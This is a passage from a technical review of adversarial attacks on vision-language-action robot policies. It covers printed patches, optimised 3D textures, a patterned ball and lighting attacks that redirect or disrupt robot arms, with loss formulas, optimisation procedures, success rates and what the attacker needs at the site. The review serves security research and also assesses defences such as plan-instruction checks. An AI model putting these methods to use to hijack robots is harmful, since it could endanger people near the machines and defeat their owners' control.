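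The tokens r* make up the wrong plan, x′ is the image with the patch, and I is the user's unchanged instruction. Each term in the sum measures how unlikely the policy is to produce the next token of the wrong plan, given the earlier ones. The least likely tokens add the most to the loss: a token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The researchers targeted only the box for GraspVLA and only the path for MolmoAct.

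The action term does the same for the movements, using token probabilities for MolmoAct and squared distances between paths for the two continuous policies. The content term makes the patch resemble a chosen picture, and the smoothness term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The researchers left the content and smoothness terms out of the simulated tests and used them to disguise printed patches.

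#### Results in simulation

For each task, the researchers optimised one patch using 25 arrangements of the objects. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Patch | GraspVLA | MolmoAct | InstructVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Trained on actions only | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on reasoning only | 69.0% | 49.5% | 4.0% |
| Trained on both | 75.8% | 48.1% | 33.7% |

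On ten new arrangements, the patches trained on both did almost as well, at 75.2%, 48.0% and 31.6%, so they evidently didn't depend on each object's exact position.

For GraspVLA and MolmoAct, changing the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the effect. With the reasoning-only patch, however, InstructVLA generated the attacker's subtask but the arm kept repeating the same movement. It completed the task only when the action term was added. MolmoAct's result is harder to reconcile with the shuffling experiment, in which its reasoning had no clear priority over its instruction. This may be because the patch stays in view when the policy generates its actions, so it could influence them directly as well as through the reasoning.

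Although the action-only patches almost always failed, later experiments on other policies show that an attacker can also redirect policies that do not reason.

### Targets that go out of date

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained action-only patches in simulation against five VLAs that have no reasoning stage. The robots completed the attacker's task in 46.2% of rollouts on new layouts. Attacks can redirect a robot through its reasoning, but evidently they can also redirect one that has no reasoning stage.

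Ye and colleagues then tried to improve on this figure by dealing with the problem of drift. Recorded targets assume that the arm follows the recorded path. If the patch has pushed the gripper 5 centimetres to one side, the recorded movement "straight down" makes it close on nothing. Their method, TRACO, rebuilds the targets by repeating a cycle:

1. Run the robot with the current patch and the user's instruction, and record the states it reaches.
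2. Take some of those states, remove the patch from the image, and give the same policy the attacker's instruction. Its output becomes the new target.
3. Adjust the patch so that the policy produces this output with the patch in view and the user's instruction.

The policy thus supplies the corrections itself, from wherever the arm is. The idea comes from DAgger, which trains a robot by having an expert show what to do in states the robot has reached on its own. TRACO keeps the policy fixed and changes only the patch.

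#### Choosing which states to correct

One pattern has to work for the whole task, so an update that improves the grasp can ruin the approach. TRACO compares the gripper's position at set times with a successful run of the attacker's task. In the LIBERO tests, a run is on track until the gripper strays more than 4 centimetres from that path. The last state on track is called the frontier. If F is the average error at the frontier and P the average error at the earlier states, TRACO minimises:

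½ (F² + P²)

Squaring F and P balances them automatically, because the gradient, F · ∇F + P · ∇P, weights each term by its current value. If F is 0.4 and P is 0.1, the frontier term gets four times the weight. If the updates start to damage the approach, P grows, and so does its weight.

#### How much it helps

TRACO raised the patches' average success rate across the five VLAs from 46.6% to 53.5% on the layouts used in training, and from 46.2% to 50.6% on new ones. The patches covered about 3.5% of the image. The effect varied considerably between policies. On the training layouts, success rose from 36.0% to 50.8% against one policy, barely changed against another, and fell from 23.6% to 19.2% against a policy modelled on OpenVLA-OFT. With only five task pairs per policy, one or two lucky patches could account for a gain of 4 points.

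TRACO's large improvements came from a different attack, a faint pattern spread over the entire image. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 43.2% to 75.9%. An attacker can't print such a pattern and put it on a table, so most of TRACO's advantage is available only to someone who has already broken into the camera feed.

TRACO can also use *TRAP*'s loss. Against InstructVLA, this combination made the robot complete the attacker's task in 53.6% of rollouts on new layouts, compared with 44.0% for *TRAP* alone.

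### Natural-looking patches that force one action

In DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker chooses one action, such as staying still or moving forward, and uses a patch to try to make the robot repeat it for as long as the patch is in view. This is easier than sending the arm to another object because it doesn't require a correct sequence of movements. DURA's main contribution is that its patches look like ordinary pictures, while most adversarial patches look like coloured noise.

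It uses a latent diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages from a compressed version of it. DURA takes an ordinary picture, adds some noise, and removes it in 200 steps, changing the result slightly after each one:

z_adv(t − 1) = u − s · g, where u = Denoise( 0.8 · z_adv(t) + 0.2 · z_clean(t) )

Here z_adv is the compressed patch, and z_clean is its counterpart at the same stage of a run without an attack. Blending in 20% of the clean version keeps the patch close to a natural image. The vector g points in the direction that moves the robot's action further from the attacker's choice, so subtracting g, scaled by the step size s, moves the action closer.

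The white-box version computes g from the policy's gradients. The query-based version can't do this, because its attacker sees only the actions that the policy returns. It tries K random changes, εₖ, and estimates:

g ≈ (1/K) · Σ (Lₖ − b) · c · εₖ

Lₖ measures how far the policy's action was from the chosen one after change k, b is a reference value that reduces random error, and c is a constant for that step. Changes that weakened the attack receive more weight, and the subtraction moves the patch away from them.

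With K at 2,048 and 100 updates, one patch takes 204,800 queries. OpenVLA usually processes six images a second, so this would take about nine and a half hours if the attacker tried each change on only one image. DURA tries each change on a batch of images, which would take longer. An attacker who rents the policy might be able to run this many queries, but its owner would have a good chance of noticing.

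#### Control and failure

*Hidden in Plain Sight* defines attack success as task failure but also reports "attack precision", the average share of steps in which the robot's action matches the one the attacker chose. The table gives both measures for OpenVLA in LIBERO.

| Condition | Task failure | Steps matching the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | Not reported |
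| Query-based patch | 86.0% | 67.3% |
| White-box patch | 100% | 82.0% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence of control. With the white-box patch, the arm behaved as the attacker wanted in 82% of steps, compared with a quarter without it. The baseline had no patch, so this comparison can't rule out the mere presence of a patch as the cause, although the paper says it does. An ordinary picture raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points and may also have made the arm hesitate, but it probably wouldn't explain the whole increase in the behavior the attacker wanted.

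The paper's "Physical" results, including a failure rate of 79.3% for the query-based patches, come from the LIBERO simulator, as in the 2024 study.

With DURA's patches, OpenVLA still failed in 90% of rollouts under heavy JPEG compression (quality 10), whereas the DRIFT patch against π0 lost most of its effect at quality 50. The two results are not directly comparable because the policies and the attackers' goals differ. Still, a pattern made of smooth shapes should also lose less in printing than one that depends on fine detail.

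### Printed patches on real arms

The trials below are all bench tests. Each result is the number of trials in which the robot did what the attacker chose.

| Trial | Printed patch | Attacker's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRAP*, GraspVLA on a Franka arm | 20 × 20 cm, uncovered | Pick up the knife, not the carrot | 5 of 15 |
| *TRAP*, same robot | 57 × 43 cm tablecloth with objects on it | Pick up the knife, not the carrot | 19 of 50 |
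| *TRAP*, same robot, better disguised pattern | 57 × 43 cm tablecloth with objects on it | Pick up the knife, not the carrot | 17 of 50 |
| Ye and colleagues, action-only patch on an SO-101 arm | On a wall, size not given | Pick up the watch, not the toy bee | 4 of 15 |
| Ye and colleagues, TRACO patch, same robot | On the same part of the wall, size not given | Pick up the watch, not the toy bee | 8 of 15 |
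| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Franka arm | Size not given | Stop, or move forward | No trial count |

#### The knife and the carrot

In 13 of 15 trials with the 20-centimetre patch, GraspVLA's reasoning went wrong in at least one step, but the arm picked up the knife in only 5. The patch nearly always changed the plan briefly, but the change often did not last long enough to redirect the arm. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

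The researchers identified several reasons for the failures. Large arm movements produced images unlike those used to make the patch. Sometimes GraspVLA drew its box around the patch instead of the knife, possibly because the pattern had come to resemble the knife. GraspVLA also starts each chunk of movements from random numbers, so the same image can lead to different movements.

The tablecloth is a more plausible disguise, but it is about the size of four sheets of A4 paper, six times the area of the square patch. The attack depends heavily on patch size. In simulation, MolmoAct mostly followed the user's instruction when the patch covered 1.9% of the image, barely moved at 2.6%, and shifted towards the attacker's task only with larger patches. A patch of intermediate size would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted the robot to fail.

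The tablecloth worked with objects on top of it, which is surprising because covering the middle tenth of a simulated patch reduced redirection of GraspVLA to zero, and covering a tenth at the edge left it at 8.6%. The cloth's larger area probably helped, though no experiment isolates this effect. The researchers also give examples, without success rates, of the cloth working with objects added, removed or rearranged, under different lighting, and in a second task where the arm picks up scissors instead of a computer mouse.

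#### The watch and the toy bee

Ye and colleagues tested their patches on an SO-101, a small, low-cost arm, running a policy with no reasoning stage. They first checked that the arm could do both tasks without a patch. Given the matching instruction, it picked up the toy bee in all 15 trials and the watch in 14 of 15 (93.3%). This check matters because a patch cannot make a robot do something it is unable to do. *TRAP* reports no equivalent figures for its arm.

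They then told the arm to pick up the bee and put each patch in the same place on the wall. The TRACO patch sent the arm to the watch in 8 of 15 trials (53.3%), compared with 4 of 15 (26.7%) for the patch trained on fixed action targets. Chance could account for a difference of four trials, so the evidence that patches can redirect a real arm is stronger than the evidence that TRACO makes them better at it. The experiment also provides little evidence about other positions, since both patches were tested only in that spot.

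Neither group reports testing a printed control patch. That omission matters less for redirection than for failure, because a distracted robot drops or misses objects but rarely completes a different task. With random patches, the robot completed the attacker's task in at most 3.4% of simulated rollouts in either paper. Distraction alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the robot went to the knife in 19 of 50 trials.

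#### The bread and the basket

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a Franka arm was moving a slice of bread into a basket under a single fixed camera. When the researchers put a printed patch in view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. They also report a patch that made the arm move forward.

Switching the effect on and off within one run is good evidence that the sheet caused it. But the researchers didn't run the same test with an ordinary picture, and an arm may also stop when any unfamiliar sheet appears. They also don't say whether the printed patch came from the white-box or the query-based version of the attack, so there is no clear evidence that an attacker limited to queries could stop a physical robot.

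#### What the attacker needed from the site

Both redirection attacks used measurements from the room and the target policy's weights. One of the measurements was a homography, the perspective calculation described earlier, which requires knowing where the patch will appear in the robot's camera image. GraspVLA uses a front camera and a side camera, so the patch had to work from two angles.

Both groups also calibrated colour with a printed chart. The *TRAP* researchers corrected the colours with a small neural network, and without this correction the simulated patch looked clearly different from the printed one. Ye and colleagues used a cubic polynomial and photographed their chart with the robot's own camera.

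Someone who briefly visits a workshop could measure a table and photograph a chart. Getting images from the robot's camera is harder, and TRACO also needs the robot to run with each new version of the patch. In the InstructVLA tests, it needed an average of 56 runs per task. That is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot the attacker would have to be an insider or have a close copy of the whole set-up.

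### Changed wording and changed models

The attacker also has to predict what the user will say, because rephrasing the instruction can weaken the attack. For the task on which each simulated attack worked best, *TRAP* redirected MolmoAct in 72.0% of rollouts with the original instruction and 70.6% with a rephrased one, such as "grasp the orange" for "pick orange". For InstructVLA, which reasons in words, the rate fell from 67.4% to 25.1%. Ye and colleagues found a similar drop. On the training layouts, attack success fell from 72.8% to 19.6% with TRACO and from 64.0% to 24.4% without it, so TRACO lost its advantage.

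Even a patch trained on several instructions usually failed to redirect the robot when the instructions named objects on the table. Such patches succeeded in 0.7% of rollouts with MolmoAct, 6.0% with GraspVLA and 25.0% with InstructVLA. A household robot that hears a request in many forms would be a difficult target, much harder than a factory robot that receives the same stored instruction all day.

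Redirection also transferred poorly, even between versions of one model. A *TRAP* patch made on a fine-tuned MolmoAct succeeded in 48.1% of rollouts on that version and 18.4% on the pretrained one. For InstructVLA, success fell from 33.1% to 9.2% when the target model also received readings of the robot's own state. Ye and colleagues moved patches from the reasoning version of InstructVLA to a version that used state readings and didn't reason. Success was at most 12.0% on the training layouts and 8.0% on new ones, and the arm's path usually stayed closer to the user's task than to the attacker's.

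Patches that only cause failure have transferred between models better than patches that redirect the robot, at least among models related to OpenVLA. Privately fine-tuning a public policy may therefore protect a company more against redirection than against disruption.

### Checking the plan against the instruction

A defender can also inspect the reasoning that *TRAP* exploits. If the user asks for a carrot and GraspVLA draws a box around a knife, software can detect the mismatch before the arm moves. *TRAP* presents a check for each type of reasoning. For GraspVLA, a separate object detector finds the requested object and compares its position with the policy's box. For MolmoAct, the software compares the planned path with the detected object, and for InstructVLA it compares the meaning of the subtask with that of the instruction.

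The checks rejected 87% to 93% of attacked cases and took 3 to 202 milliseconds. They also rejected 13% to 23% of normal cases, which is too many if the robot has to stop each time. Waiting for several mismatches in a row would reduce the false alarms, and might still catch an attack in time because redirection has to last for most of the task. The researchers didn't test a patch designed to fool both the checks and the policy. This kind of check also can't be used on a policy that produces no plan, such as the one Ye and colleagues redirected on the SO-101 arm.

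## Adversarial textures and objects placed in the workspace

The patches in the previous sections were flat, including the print that Liu and colleagues put beneath an object. An attacker can also put an adversarial pattern on a solid object, such as the bowl the robot has to pick up or a ball left on the table.

An adversarial pattern is harder to design for a solid object than for a flat sheet taped to a wall. The sheet stays still, but a bowl rises and turns with the gripper, whose fingers cover part of it. A fixed camera and a wrist camera may see opposite sides of the bowl at the same moment. A single camera sees at most half of a ball's surface at once, so the pattern has to work from every side.

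However, a solid object's size in the image changes less with viewing angle than a flat sheet's. A sheet viewed at an angle φ from head-on shows only cos φ of its full area, which is half at 60 degrees and about a sixth at 80, while a ball has the same outline from every direction.

Four studies from 2026 attacked robots using adversarial textures or objects in the workspace. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, March) used a textured cube and cylinder to draw a gripper away from its target. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, April) changed the texture of the objects that VLAs had to handle. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, August) used one texture for ten tasks, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, September) used a patterned ball.

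| Attack | Physical object | How the researchers applied the texture | Control with an ordinary texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tex3D | 3D-printed versions of the handled objects | Not stated in the main text | Plain colours and random noise in simulation; ordinary prints on the robot |
| UniTexture | None | In the simulator only | Original texture and random noise, in simulation |
| Patterned ball | 3D-printed ball | Not stated | None |
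| Cube and cylinder | Cube and cylinder | Not stated | None |

### Passing gradients through a renderer

A 3D model consists of a mesh, which is a surface made of small triangles, and a texture, which is a flat image wrapped around it. To draw the object, a renderer calculates which point of the texture each pixel shows and how much light falls there. To improve the texture, an attacker has to work backwards from the robot's action to the pixels, then from the pixels to the texture. Standard robot simulators don't support the step from pixels to texture.

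Tex3D, UniTexture and *Beyond the Patch* get around this in the same way. The simulator draws the scene, a second renderer that supports gradients draws the object under attack, and the software combines the two images:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · R(θ; C, P)

This is the equation for pasting a flat patch, with the rendered object R replacing the transformed patch. R depends on the texture θ, the camera position C and the object's position P. The mask M covers the object's pixels.

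Suppose one pixel shows a blend of 70% texture point A and 30% point B, and the light there reduces its brightness to 80%. If brightening the pixel by one unit raises the attacker's score by 2, brightening A by one unit raises it by 2 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 1.12. The software adds up these contributions from every pixel and frame in which A appears. The cameras rarely see the underside of a bowl, so a point there hardly affects the score.

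If the second renderer's lighting or geometry differs from the simulator's, the finished texture may work only in the second renderer. The attacker therefore has to match the two before starting.

### Tex3D

Chen and colleagues call this split "foreground-background decoupling." They match the second renderer's camera geometry and lighting to those of MuJoCo, the simulator that draws the LIBERO scenes. To check the match, they ran OpenVLA on combined images where the objects had their ordinary textures. Its failure rate rose by at most 1.2 percentage points on any suite.

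Matching the lighting and camera geometry also makes the attack stronger. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 88.1% with the full method, 76.8% without the lighting correction and 65.8% without the matched camera geometry. Drawing the whole scene in the second renderer was slightly less effective, at 84.6%, and took about 25 seconds per update instead of 7.

The attack also gives more weight to the frames in which the robot's movement is most sensitive. In one example, the weight was 0.20 at the start of the run, 0.37 during the reach, 0.90 at the grasp and 0.20 when the robot put the object down. Weighting every frame equally lowered the failure rate by about 6 percentage points, to 82.1%. Even a texture optimised on a single frame made OpenVLA fail in 69.0% of rollouts.

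The table gives failure rates in LIBERO, with 50 rollouts per task. The last five columns are for the untargeted attack.

| Policy | Ordinary texture, average | Random texture, average | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Attack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 95.8% | 81.1% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 76.0% |
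| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 74.9% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 71.8% | 65.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 69.3% |

The project page by Chen and colleagues gives 83.2% for OpenVLA on Object and 90.3% on Long, but the same average.

The controls are better than in most patch studies because they include plain green, red, yellow and blue objects as well as random noise. With the plain colours, OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite was between 18.8% and 24.4%, compared with 15.6% for the original texture. An unfamiliar colour therefore explains little of the 95.8% failure rate.

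A targeted version, which steers the gripper towards a different place at each step, raised average failure rates by only another 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The researchers judged its accuracy by how close the robot's actions came to the chosen ones, which is weaker evidence of control than *TRAP*'s count of completed wrong tasks.

The textures also transferred between model families. Those built on OpenVLA made π0 fail in 39.7% of rollouts on average and π0.5 in 32.1%. Lu and colleagues' flat patches, also built on OpenVLA, made π0 fail at most 16.5% of the time. One likely reason is that Tex3D alters the object the robot has to find and grasp, while a pasted patch usually sits off to one side.

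Some of the textures looked close to normal. The researchers limited each colour value to a change of 16, 32 or 64 out of 255 levels, and reported a sharp rise in failures even at the lowest limit. But 16 levels is only about 6% of the range, and the combined colour errors of a printer, a lamp and a camera could easily be that large, so the faintest textures are probably the least likely to keep working outside the simulator.

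#### The printed objects

For the bench test, the researchers 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of the objects for pick-and-place tasks. A Franka Panda arm with a single colour camera ran 100 trials per task. When the researchers shifted positions in the scene, the failure rate was 66.8% to 67.6% with the adversarial objects, 40.8% to 50.8% with a flat patch of the kind used against OpenVLA in 2024, and 49.8% to 56.6% with the same kind of patch trained with EOT.

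This is the best evidence that a textured object can disrupt a VLA on a real arm, and does so more reliably than a flat patch. But it compares one attack with another, so it doesn't show how many of the failures would have happened with ordinary prints.

A comparison in simulation supports this. Changing the camera angle lowered the failure rate caused by the flat patch from 100% to 67.4%, and rotating objects lowered it to 63.4%. The failure rate caused by Tex3D stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across changes in camera angle, object rotation and object position.

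### One texture for ten tasks

A Tex3D attacker makes a separate texture for each task. Dai and colleagues tested whether one texture could work for a whole suite of tasks, with different instructions and scene arrangements. They retextured either the plate or the bowl, because both appear in all ten tasks of the Spatial and Goal suites.

The software first calibrates the second renderer using images of the object with its original texture. It adjusts the light's position and colour and the material's shininess until the rendered object matches the simulator's. It then keeps these values fixed and changes only the texture.

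The attack aims to make the robot move upwards at every step. Against OpenVLA, it raises the probability of the token for the largest upward movement. Flow-matching policies such as π0.5 have no such token, so the researchers take the normal chunk of actions, replace every vertical value with 1 to get A*, and mix the result with random noise ε:

A(t) = t · ε + (1 − t) · A*

The mixture is pure noise at t = 1 and the attacker's chunk, A*, at t = 0. A flow-matching policy producing A* would predict the velocity ε − A* from this mixture. The software changes the texture to bring π0.5's prediction for the vertical value as close as possible to that velocity, and ignores the other values.

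The researchers measured control separately from failure by running the policy twice from the same state at each step, with and without the texture, and comparing the vertical values. The last column gives the average upward shift on a scale from −1 to 1. Each success rate comes from 100 rollouts.

| Policy and suite | Object | Success, no change | Success, random texture | Success, UniTexture | Upward shift |
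|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | Plate | 99% | 97% | 33% | 0.106 |
| π0.5, Spatial | Bowl | 99% | 98% | 40% | 0.179 |
| π0.5, Goal | Plate | 97% | 97% | 77% | 0.066 |
| π0.5, Goal | Bowl | 97% | 95% | 72% | 0.049 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Plate | 84% | 80% | 53% | 0.030 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Bowl | 84% | 53% | 25% | −0.024 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Plate | 80% | 67% | 58% | 0.019 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Bowl | 80% | 62% | 29% | 0.025 |

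Against π0.5, the optimised texture pushed the arm upwards in all ten Spatial tasks, as intended. Random noise on the object made almost no difference. In one failed rollout, the arm repeatedly corrected downwards and then drifted up again.

OpenVLA failed often but not in the chosen direction. Its success rate fell furthest with the bowl on the Spatial suite, even though the average shift there was slightly downwards. Random noise on the bowl accounted for about half of that drop. With the plate on the Goal suite, the gap between the random and optimised textures was 9 points, which could be due to chance with 100 rollouts per texture.

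Tex3D's random textures had a smaller effect, raising OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite by 9 points, possibly because the noise was weaker or on different objects. One random texture is not a complete control, because policies may tolerate some ordinary changes of appearance and not others.

The target direction also affected the success rate. With the plate texture on the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 33% of rollouts when the target was up, 38% to 68% for the four horizontal directions, and 91% when it was down. The arm normally descends to reach an object, so a downward push often agrees with the task.

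Textures made for π0.5 cut OpenVLA's success to between 26% and 61%, but those made for OpenVLA left π0.5's success at 92% to 97%. The second result conflicts with Tex3D, where textures made for OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in about a third of rollouts. Tex3D fitted each texture to one task, which may explain part of the difference. As with flat patches, transfer to the π models evidently depends on the attack's design.

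Dai and colleagues tested everything in simulation. Their optimisation uses the calibrated lighting and doesn't randomly vary brightness or colour, so a printed plate would probably be less effective than the simulated one.

### A patterned ball made without gradients

Yang and colleagues avoid the renderer problem by not computing gradients. Their object is a ball with a 3-centimetre radius that lies somewhere in the workspace. They attack π0 and RDT, a 1.2-billion-parameter diffusion-based VLA for two-armed robots.

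The pattern P has 128 × 128 pixels and three colours, or 49,152 numbers. To improve them, the software draws a random list Δ in which every entry is +1 or −1. It runs the robot once with the pattern P + cΔ and once with P − cΔ, where c is initially 0.01, and estimates the gradient as:

g ≈ [ L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ) ] / (2c) · Δ

This method, called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), needs only two runs per update, however many numbers the pattern has. Each estimate is very rough because it uses a single difference in score to judge the effect of all 49,152 changes. With two policies, 13 tasks and 500 updates for each policy-task pair, the optimisation takes up to 26,000 attacked rollouts.

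The score L combines task failure, distance from the normal path and abrupt changes of direction. As printed, the first two terms have the wrong sign for an algorithm that minimises L, presumably by mistake. A more serious problem is that both policies start each action from random numbers, so unless the two runs share those numbers, most of the difference between them may be due to chance.

In the simulator's easy setting, with a clear table, the ball cut the average success rate by 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for π0. In the hard setting, which adds random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects, the policies succeeded in only about a third of attempts without the ball and about 2% with it.

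Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball, and adding any object may reduce success in a cluttered scene where the policy already fails two times in three. Their test of the separate score terms partly makes up for the missing comparison. Balls optimised only for abrupt changes of direction cut success by 7.7 to 11.6 points, so the presence of a patterned ball doesn't explain the whole drop in simulation.

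The effect depended on how many cameras saw the ball. In the easy setting, π0's success fell by 39.9 points when all three cameras saw it, 31.2 with two and 18.6 with one. The wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead one (21.3 points against 14.9). A larger ball, with a 5-centimetre radius, was less effective, apparently because it often extended beyond the edge of the camera image.

#### The ball on a real robot

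The team 3D-printed the ball and put it in front of a two-armed Aloha robot for five tasks. RDT's average success rate fell by 25.6 percentage points, from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell by 31.8 points, from 60.2% to 28.4%. The paper says that success dropped by 81.4% and 82.2% "compared to simulation", but these figures are the drops on the real robot as percentages of the drops in simulation.

Those ratios are surprisingly alike, ranging only from 79.3% to 84.1% across the ten combinations of policy and task. If each success rate came from 100 trials, chance alone would typically move each ratio by 13 points or more in either direction. The paper doesn't give the number of real-world trials, so the close agreement is hard to explain. The experiment also didn't test a plain ball, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the ball as an obstacle, and it is weaker evidence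 than the printed Tex3D objects.

### Drawing a wrist camera towards a cube

*Beyond the Patch*, which appeared at the robotics conference ICRA 2026, is the most thorough bench test of whether an adversarially textured object still works when conditions change. It attacks small visuomotor policies rather than VLAs. These policies take no instruction and use images from a wrist camera to move the gripper towards one particular object. Each has a conventional image encoder, ResNet18 in the main tests, and was trained in a simulator with reinforcement learning.

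#### Keeping the object in view

A wrist camera gives the attacker an unusual problem. If the object merely disturbs the robot, the gripper may turn away, lose sight of the object and then recover. Lee and colleagues therefore pull the gripper towards the object, which keeps the pattern in the picture. The main part of their loss is:

L = 1 − cos(v, u) + 0.1 · ‖p_next − p_obj‖

Here v is the direction the gripper will face after the policy's next action, and u is the direction from the gripper to the adversarial object. The first term is zero when the gripper faces the object. The second term is the distance between the gripper's next position, p_next, and the object's position, p_obj. A third, smaller term rewards textures that draw the policy's attention from the real target to the adversarial object.

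In simulation, textures trained to pull the gripper redirected it in 80.4% of episodes and prevented it from reaching its target in 81.8%. For textures trained only to change the policy's actions, the figures were 0.04% and 15.2%. The second group also serves as a rough control, since an optimised but ineffective pattern on the same object caused few failures.

The other difficulty is that the camera captures only large blotches of colour from far away, and fine detail becomes visible as the gripper approaches. The optimisation therefore starts with mostly distant views and moves gradually to close ones, in five stages from 80 to 25 centimetres, so that the fine detail builds on a coarse pattern that already works. Sampling all distances at once lowered the redirection rate to 73.7%, and working from near to far lowered it to 67.0%.

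#### Solid object and flat patch

To compare a thin slab fairly with a solid mustard bottle, the researchers optimised the top of the slab with the same renderer and loss they used for the bottle. They ran 500 simulated episodes at each range of viewing angles. An episode counts as redirected if the gripper goes to the adversarial object, and as failed if the gripper doesn't reach its real target.

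| Viewing angle | Flat patch, redirected | Flat patch, failed | Solid object, redirected | Solid object, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The flat patch worked nearly as well as the bottle when seen almost head-on. At steep angles, it lost most of its ability to redirect the gripper but still prevented success in 44.2% of episodes. The bottle also became much less effective at these angles, so a solid shape reduces the attack's dependence on viewpoint but does not remove it.

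In further simulated tests, changing the background, adding sensor noise or brightening the light had little effect on the attack. The texture redirected the gripper in about 79% of episodes under the original conditions, 67.8% in dim light and 63.3% with a stereo camera. Textures on dog and duck shapes redirected it in 60.0% and 63.2% of episodes. Without further optimisation, the original texture also redirected policies with three other encoders (ResNet34, VGG16 and Inception-v3) in 57% to 71% of episodes.

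#### The Fetch robot

For the real trials, Lee and colleagues made a textured cube and a textured cylinder from designs optimised in simulation, with random lighting to prepare them for the real world. A Fetch robot with a wrist camera had to reach a soup can in one scene and a cube-shaped object in the other. The team ran 30 trials with each adversarial object in each scene, combining five gripper starting positions with six object positions. The robot counted as reaching an object if its gripper came within 10 centimetres of it.

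| Condition | Soup can scene, redirected | Soup can scene, failed | Cube scene, redirected | Cube scene, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cube | 71.6% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 83.0% |
| Simulation, cylinder | 76.2% | 84.6% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Robot, cube | 60.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Robot, cylinder | 73.3% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Robot, object moved during the task | 46.7% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
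| Robot, 40–70% of the object hidden | 43.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Robot, three dim settings | 50.3–53.3% | 66.7–70.0% | 46.7–50.0% | 60.0–63.3% |
| Robot, two bright settings | 53.3–56.7% | 73.3% | 50.0–53.3% | 66.7% |
| Robot, changing light | 36.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Across the basic trials, the gripper went to the adversarial object in 71 of 120 attempts and missed its target in 82. Both rates are about 15 percentage points below the simulated averages, a drop that Lee and colleagues attribute to lighting, shadows and print quality. The drop is moderate for an attack that has to work on images from a moving camera, but each figure for a single object and scene comes from only 30 trials and could be off by nearly 20 points.

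The attack held up well under steady light. In the three dim and two bright settings, failure rates were close to those in the basic trials, and redirection fell clearly only in the soup can scene. Changing light from an LED monitor beside the scene, which was a test condition and not part of the attack, reduced redirection to about a third of trials. The results support calling the attack consistently effective only under steady light, though the paper describes it that way for all of these conditions.

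Moving the object or hiding about half of it had a similar effect to changing the light, and the gripper still went to the object in roughly two out of five trials. Covering the middle tenth of *TRAP*'s simulated patches was enough to make the attack fail, but that attack was harder because it had to make the robot complete another task.

The paper reports no trials with a plain cube or cylinder and no success rate without the adversarial object, which limits what can be concluded from these numbers. In the cube scene, the adversarial cube attracted the gripper no more often than the adversarial cylinder did, so its resemblance to the cube the policy was trained to approach was probably not the main cause. The failure rates under changing light are harder to interpret, because the policy may also miss its target in that light when no adversarial object is present.

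#### From a small policy to a VLA

That these results apply to VLAs can only be inferred, and the inference is stronger for some results than for others. A solid shape's advantage at steep angles comes from geometry, so it should apply to any policy that sees the object from changing viewpoints. Tex3D's comparison with flat patches supports this for OpenVLA, at least in simulation.

The ability to attract the gripper is less certain to carry over to VLAs. The Fetch policies were trained on one task and took no instructions, so an object could replace the target if their encoders represented the two similarly. A VLA is also given the words "soup can" and has been trained on far more varied images. Its encoder is usually a transformer, whereas the transfer tests covered only older convolutional networks in policies for the same reaching task. UniTexture shows that a texture can push a VLA's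 arm in a chosen direction, but a steady upward push is much simpler than attracting the gripper, which requires the direction to change as the gripper moves.

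## Attacks through room lighting and the camera signal

In the Fetch trials, an attack that relied on a textured object became weaker under changing light from a monitor. An attacker can also use light itself, for example by dimming the room, shining a coloured lamp on the table or projecting a picture onto it, without leaving anything in the workspace. An attacker could also interfere with the camera instead of altering the scene.

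The difference shows in how a pixel gets its value. For one colour channel at one point in the image, roughly:

pixel = R · (L + A) + S

R is the share of light the surface reflects, L is the normal light, A is light the attacker adds to the scene, and S is light the attacker sends straight into the camera.

Room lighting and lamps change A over a wide area, and dimming makes it negative. For example, if a ball reflects 80% of red light and 10% of blue, white light with a strength of 1 in each channel makes it eight times as bright in red as in blue. Adding a blue lamp with a strength of 4 raises the blue value from 0.1 to 0.5, so the ratio falls to 1.6 and the ball looks purple. A projector makes A vary from point to point, which lets the attacker draw a pattern. The pattern still depends on the surface and nearly disappears on a black bin. Anyone in the room can see the added light, and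 it shows up in the image from every camera that views the scene.

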